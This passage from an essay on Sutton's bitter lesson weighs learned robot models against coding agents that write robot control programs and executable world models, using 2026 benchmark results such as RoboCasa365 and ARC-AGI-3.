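Sutton concludes that people should build in only methods for discovering structure, most importantly search and learning. The ideas he would leave out include simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, which is close to a list of core knowledge.

His evidence supports a narrower rule. The vision networks that won were mostly convolutional, and convolution builds in an assumption about spatial symmetry. It survived because it made learning more efficient without limiting what a network could learn from more data. The knowledge that failed, such as a hand-written evaluation of a chess position, does not improve when the computer gets faster. On this reading, the lesson rules out only knowledge that stops the system from benefiting from more computation. That would exclude Cyc's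 25 million statements but might allow an assumption that objects hold together.

Sutton could answer that convolution is on its way out too. Transformers lack it and also learned to recognise objects from what chicks saw, though somewhat less well. But he would then have to accept that removing the assumption means more data is needed. A chess program can easily generate more, because it has the exact rules and can play millions of games against itself. Collecting a robot's experience does not get cheaper as fast as its processor does. Brooks made a related objection in a reply a few days after the essay. He pointed out that it took human ingenuity to design convolutional networks, and that leaving things to be learned often just moves the human work elsewhere.

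### Robot models in unfamiliar places

General-purpose robot models are a good test of the disagreement, because most of their builders have followed something like Sutton's advice. Most of these models are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Such a network typically starts as a vision-language model and then learns from recordings of robots at work, often steered by people, without its designers specifying any rules about cups or kitchens.

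Small changes can still make these models fail. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) cites results for two of them, OpenVLA and π0, which succeeded more than 90% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks but scored 0% on a version that moved the objects or changed the task. The newer π0.5 scored between 17% and 38% when objects had moved, and at most 1% when the task had changed. A model that had learned where things are and how they respond should not fail this completely, so the high scores probably came in large part from repeating familiar movements.

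π0.5 has done better elsewhere. Its maker, Physical Intelligence, showed it tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Tests with less similar tasks are harsher. According to *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), it averaged 24% on tasks it had not trained on. Its results on familiar tasks were extremely uneven, from 100% for taking meat off a grill to 0% for placing cups.

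More data and better training help. The model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), trained with more than 100,000 hours of recorded robot movement, succeeded on 57.4% of tries at RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated kitchen tasks. That was 10.8 percentage points above the previous best, and the gain was largest on combinations of tasks that the model had never seen. On real robots, the model VLAct in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) scored 82.5% on long tasks under unfamiliar conditions, including one in which all the usual objects were replaced. A comparable model without VLAct's extra pretraining scored 47.5%. Both of these scores include credit for completed steps, and each task had only ten tries.

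So these models do generalise, and they improve with scale, as Sutton would expect. But 100,000 hours is about 17 years of 16-hour days, and a teenager with that much experience can cook in a stranger's kitchen. This loose comparison is consistent with the weak conclusion.

### Robots that run on programs

Chu and colleagues gave Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, access to a simulated robot through ROS 2, the standard software engineers use to read a robot's sensors and control its motors. The agent received documentation, a few basic tools and a task. It had no training on robot recordings and no access to the simulator's hidden state, so it had to work out where objects were from camera and depth images.

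With Claude Opus 5, the agent succeeded in 99.0% of attempts at seven manipulation tasks, compared with 82.6% for programs written by human experts. It scored 87.0% on the altered tasks on which OpenVLA and π0 had scored zero. In about 97% of its attempts, it wrote programs to process sensor data, for example by turning depth images into three-dimensional points and calculating where the hand should go. Code had helped the measuring agent in the flip test in the same way.

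The kitchen tasks of RoboCasa365 were much harder. The agent completed only 26.3% of the task combinations that other systems had seen in training and 28.1% of the unfamiliar ones. Its success rate did not drop on the unfamiliar combinations because it had trained on none of the tasks, whereas RLDX-1, a learned policy, fell to 5.0%.

A November 2026 test of simulated humanoids suggests where such agents fail. As Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, nine language models wrote code to direct a robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts at household and industrial tasks, and all nine steered perfectly around the packages in a warehouse. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher. The robots that moved a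 box onto a shelf pressed it between their palms without closing their fingers. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after the researchers had told them it was fragile.

### World models written as code

A coding agent can also write the world model itself as a program. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had agents do this for the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. After some moves, the agent writes Python code describing how it thinks each action changes the game. This code is a transition function like the table for the cup, but with general rules instead of separate entries. The agent also writes code that redraws the screen from the state, and a planner that searches for a winning sequence of moves.

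A checking program then replays every recorded move inside the model and compares the predicted screen with the real one, cell by cell. If they differ, the agent must revise the rules. The agent is also told repeatedly to replace special cases with simpler shared rules, which are more likely to hold on the next level. When it carries out a plan, another program stops it at the first move whose result differs from the prediction. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1%.

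GPT-5.5 without such software had scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Models often understood the immediate effect of an action but drew a false conclusion about how the game worked. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the lower one comes from harder, non-public games, but the difference seemed to show how much an explicit, tested model could help.

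Rodionov then tested which parts of the system mattered, and the results were less favorable to its design. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four agents, all of which could write and run code. One was required only to keep a description of the game in words, and the others had progressively more requirements. Each played the 25 public games once with two models at two levels of reasoning effort.

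| What the agent had to maintain | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 34.2% | 40.7% | 58.9% | 72.5% |
| Description and program | 33.5% | 44.7% | 51.2% | 69.7% |
| The same, with prompts to simplify | 30.6% | 53.1% | 58.4% | 73.1% |
| The same, with templates and exact checks | 39.2% | 53.7% | 65.6% | 74.8% |

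The full system always came first, sometimes by less than a point, and used about two to three times as much computation as the agent that kept only a description. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse when it had to maintain a program without the checks. A better model or more reasoning usually made a bigger difference than the design did. With the later GPT-5.6 at its highest effort, the agent with only a description finished every game and scored 96.0%, against 98.8% for the full system. GPT-5.6 came out after the games became public, and its training data may have included them, so its scores are better evidence that the extra design is becoming less valuable than of how well the agents would play new games.

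Other teams had similar experiences. Tufa Labs won a mid-year ARC-AGI-3 prize with a small open model that plays by writing Python. The team told ARC Prize that hand-made tools had hurt the model and that it did better when it improvised. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs also won the year's main ARC-AGI-3 contest, with a score of 72.56%.

These systems offer evidence for both sides. What the agents write resembles what Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez asked for, with an explicit state, separate rules, a planner, and a new plan when a prediction fails, so explicit structure seems useful. But no person wrote the rules of any game into the agent, and the structure people did supply mattered less as the models improved, much as the bitter lesson predicts. The results from 2026 therefore favour letting systems learn the structure over having people build it in.

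Coding agents don't support the case for learning from scratch. Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can", not ones that contain what people have already discovered. A coding agent discovers the rules of a new game, but it learned to program from code that people wrote, and it picked up their habit of describing a world as objects with properties and rules for changing them. In a 2025 interview, Sutton himself described language models as partly a way of putting in human knowledge. The robot agents also rely on ROS 2, which took years of engineering.

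People may not have to build the remaining tools by hand either. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra controlled physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically needed 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then used OpenAI's coding agent to develop tools that let the model adjust its speed and send several commands at once. With only the tools changed, the model succeeded in all 10 attempts, typically in 4 minutes, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $164 to $13.
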